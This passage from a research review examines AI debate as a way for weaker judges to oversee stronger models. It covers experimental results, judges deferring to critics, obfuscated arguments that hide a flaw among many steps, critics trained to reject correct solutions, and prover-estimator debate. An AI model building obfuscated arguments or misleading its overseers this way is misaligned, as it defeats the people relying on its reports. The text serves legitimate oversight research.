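| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 74% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | Qwen3-4B, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 68% | gpt-oss-20B, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63% | Gemini 3 Flash, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 61% | Claude Opus 4.5, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

The last column covers only cases where the judge's verdict was right. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. On the programming tasks, giving the judge a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same benefit, so the critic's benefit probably did not come from the extra computation.

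The table shows that a judge doesn't need to be good at solving the problems. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight, but its verdicts improved as much as those of the Qwen judge, which solved nearly two-thirds of its tasks. The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Finding the rule is hard, but once someone proposes one, the judge can test it against the examples. Programs can be checked in a similar way, because a critic can name an input on which the program fails. As long as harder questions can be checked like this, verdicts could stay accurate even when the judge couldn't find the answer itself.

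The critic's advantage over the judge in telling right solutions from wrong ones mattered more. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's score with a critic came within 3 points of the critic's own score. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that difference alone did not predict where debate would help.

Debate should help most on questions that are too hard for the judge but well within the critic's ability, and much less on questions at the limit of what the best models can do. Suppose the critic classifies 90% of solutions correctly and the judge alone 70%. A judge that followed the critic would gain 20 percentage points, and the possible gain would grow if the questions became harder for the judge but not for the critic. If the questions were hard for both, so that the critic was right 60% of the time and the judge 55%, following the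 critic would add only 5 points, and the verdicts would still be wrong 40% of the time.

Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring the critic's advantage before using debate to supply rewards. This is straightforward on questions with known answers, but the measurement may not carry over to other tasks. When they later added competition mathematics, debate beat consultancy for the gpt-oss pair, which had shown no significant gain on code. Even there, the critic gave the judge no real advantage over reading the solution alone. Macro-F1 was 0.750 when the judge saw only the proposer's solution, fell to 0.682 when the proposer argued further, and recovered to 0.746 after a full debate with the critic.

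### Whether the judge checks or copies

A judge can match its critic's accuracy either by checking the objections or by believing them. The judges in the three successful pairs nearly always did some checking, but after a later analysis, Elasky and colleagues doubted how much it contributed. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of solutions it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The researchers now think that judges often just approved the critic's opinion, although they were instructed to verify the solution themselves.

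The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, which would lower the judge's score even without the critic's influence. The lower score is still a concern for supervision, because critics make more mistakes on harder questions, and a judge that can't correct those mistakes will become less accurate along with its critic.

Julian Michael also objected that this was not really adversarial debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer and had no reward for attacking correct solutions. The critic's stance was its best guess, so it made sense for a weaker judge to follow it. In the training by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, the critic was rewarded when solutions were rejected, and it almost stopped conceding that solutions were right. A judge that followed such a critic would reject nearly everything. The researchers wanted a realistic comparison in which no debater has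 to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, and they plan to test both kinds of debate under training.

Michael also worried about the scoring, because macro-F1 favours judges that divide their verdicts evenly. If half the solutions are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges accept more, so debate could score higher without producing more accurate verdicts. In response, the researchers reported ordinary accuracy, which rose by about 11 points for each pair on the puzzles and by 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code. The gain in accuracy was real, but smaller than macro-F1 had suggested.

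### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the examples so far, the critic could back up its objection whenever it was right, for example with an input on which a program fails. On harder questions, a critic may know that an argument's conclusion is false without being able to say which step is wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that people defending wrong answers could build such arguments, which researchers call obfuscated arguments.

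Suppose, for example, that a proposer claims a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The proposer divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these 1,000 claims is false. The critic can quickly learn from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them with an ordinary computer. The critic therefore has to guess which range to attack. In 999 cases out of 1,000 it picks a range with no factor, so the proposer wins that dispute and the judge accepts a false claim.

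In the earlier debate about counting primes, the opponent could trace the error to a claim the judge could check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that the opponent here can do no better than guess at random which claim is false, so it can't efficiently show the judge where the error is.

In this case, the critic could get around the problem by walking the judge through the test, but often no such shortcut exists. Lechner and colleagues expect AI systems' advantage over people to come less from raw computing ability than from facts learned about the world. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a system that has probably learned regularities in the problems nature produces. A critic with that sort of knowledge might recognise a false claim about a protein but have no short argument against it.

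Training the judge on easy questions could make it more vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaws the critic can't pinpoint. On easy questions, a capable critic can nearly always find the flaw in a false argument, so the judge learns to accept any argument in which the critic finds nothing specific. This rule could work perfectly in training and on held-out questions of the same kind, but it would fail on obfuscated arguments, and the judge would assign high confidence to the wrong verdict.

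The opposite rule, in which the judge gives in whenever the critic insists that there is an error somewhere, is no safer, because it lets the critic defeat any long argument, including correct ones. Wells and colleagues saw something similar when their critic learned to condemn correct solutions without naming a mistake. The judge has trouble telling an honest critic that can't locate a real flaw from a dishonest one that has invented it.

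Elasky and colleagues say the problem of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their experiments, because the theory behind it assumes a different form of debate and particular gaps in computing power. Their tasks also have specific errors that a critic can often demonstrate. Most tasks in this field have such errors, so good results on them provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Nearly all experiments also use free-form debate, in which the debaters write speeches and need not divide their claims into parts. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine this approach in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

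### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different form of debate in 2025 so that an honest opponent would no longer have to find the flaw. They replaced the critic with an estimator, which says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. As Guan and Hou describe it, the debate has four steps:

1. The proposer, here called the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims.
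2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The proposer chooses the one whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the debate continues with that claim.
4. When a claim is simple enough, the judge checks it.

The proposer earns its reward by showing that the estimator's probabilities are wrong. Suppose a false conclusion depends on 100 steps, one of them is wrong, and the estimator can't tell which. It can honestly give every step a 99% chance of being right. The proposer then gains very little by picking a correct step, since the estimator already expected it to be correct. But if errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only

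0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

so the conclusion has little support. The estimator has defeated the argument without finding the mistake. It can't defeat sound arguments by being unfairly sceptical, either. If it gave a correct step only a 50% chance, the proposer could choose that step, show that it was right, and win a substantial reward.

A long but sound argument is still difficult for this method. If each of its 100 steps has a 99.99% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 99% chance. The estimator would have to tell 99% from 99.99% at every step, which would be hard for any model. The proof therefore assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the conclusion. An argument with several independent lines of evidence can meet this condition, but one that depends on every step may not.

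Under this assumption, honest debaters can win with about as much computing power as dishonest ones, according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). Two more assumptions matter for training. A true claim must break down into parts the judge can check, which may exclude much of what a model knows only from experience. The estimator must also respond well to whatever the proposer does, and the proof doesn't show that ordinary training would teach it to.

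Guan and Hou's small Llama models failed to learn this form of debate on questions from QuALITY. The estimator trained after every round of debates, and its score got worse the further its probabilities were from the truth, which in principle should have taught it to give accurate ones. But its accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a published example its estimates were all close to 50%, although it could read the whole story.

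Guan and Hou argue that the failure was not due only to the models' size, but the experiment is too small to support that. They trained the smallest model for up to 100 rounds and updated the proposer only every fifth round, or about 20 times, so it is not surprising that the proposer barely changed. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. They themselves list small models, short debates and limited computing power among the likely causes.

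They also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The result shows that small models struggled to play the game at all, but it doesn't show whether the game would stop a capable debater from obfuscating. The researchers propose training the estimator on its own until its probabilities are accurate, then training both sides together, and only then testing it on long arguments with hidden errors.

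### No direct test on harder questions

Nobody appears to have trained a judge or debaters on debates about easy questions and then tested them on harder ones. Arnesen and colleagues came fairly close when they compared easy and hard questions, but their debaters had trained on both.

Researchers could run this test by extending the GPT-4o experiment, because Kordi and colleagues have already sorted MMLU-Pro questions by how hard they are for models. They would train a weak judge on debates about the easiest questions, freeze it, and measure the accuracy of its verdicts on each harder group. Comparing it with a blind judge trained on the same easy questions would show how much accuracy the debates add at each level of difficulty. Comparing it with a judge trained on debates about hard questions would show how much accuracy is lost by training on easy ones. Using several debaters, each with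 its own training debates, would help separate the effect of stronger arguments from the familiarity that worried Michael.

The judge's own knowledge could still distort the results. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which a simple form of oversight seemed to help people. They suggest that people could have done well by relying on their own knowledge for the questions they could already answer, a strategy that stops working as models become more capable. They call for tests with increasingly difficult problems.

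Exam questions might not be hard enough to test whether a judge trained on easy debates can resist obfuscated arguments. Most have fairly short solutions, so a capable critic can usually find the mistake in a wrong one. Researchers would also need questions with known answers but very long arguments, and debaters skilled enough to hide an error in those arguments.
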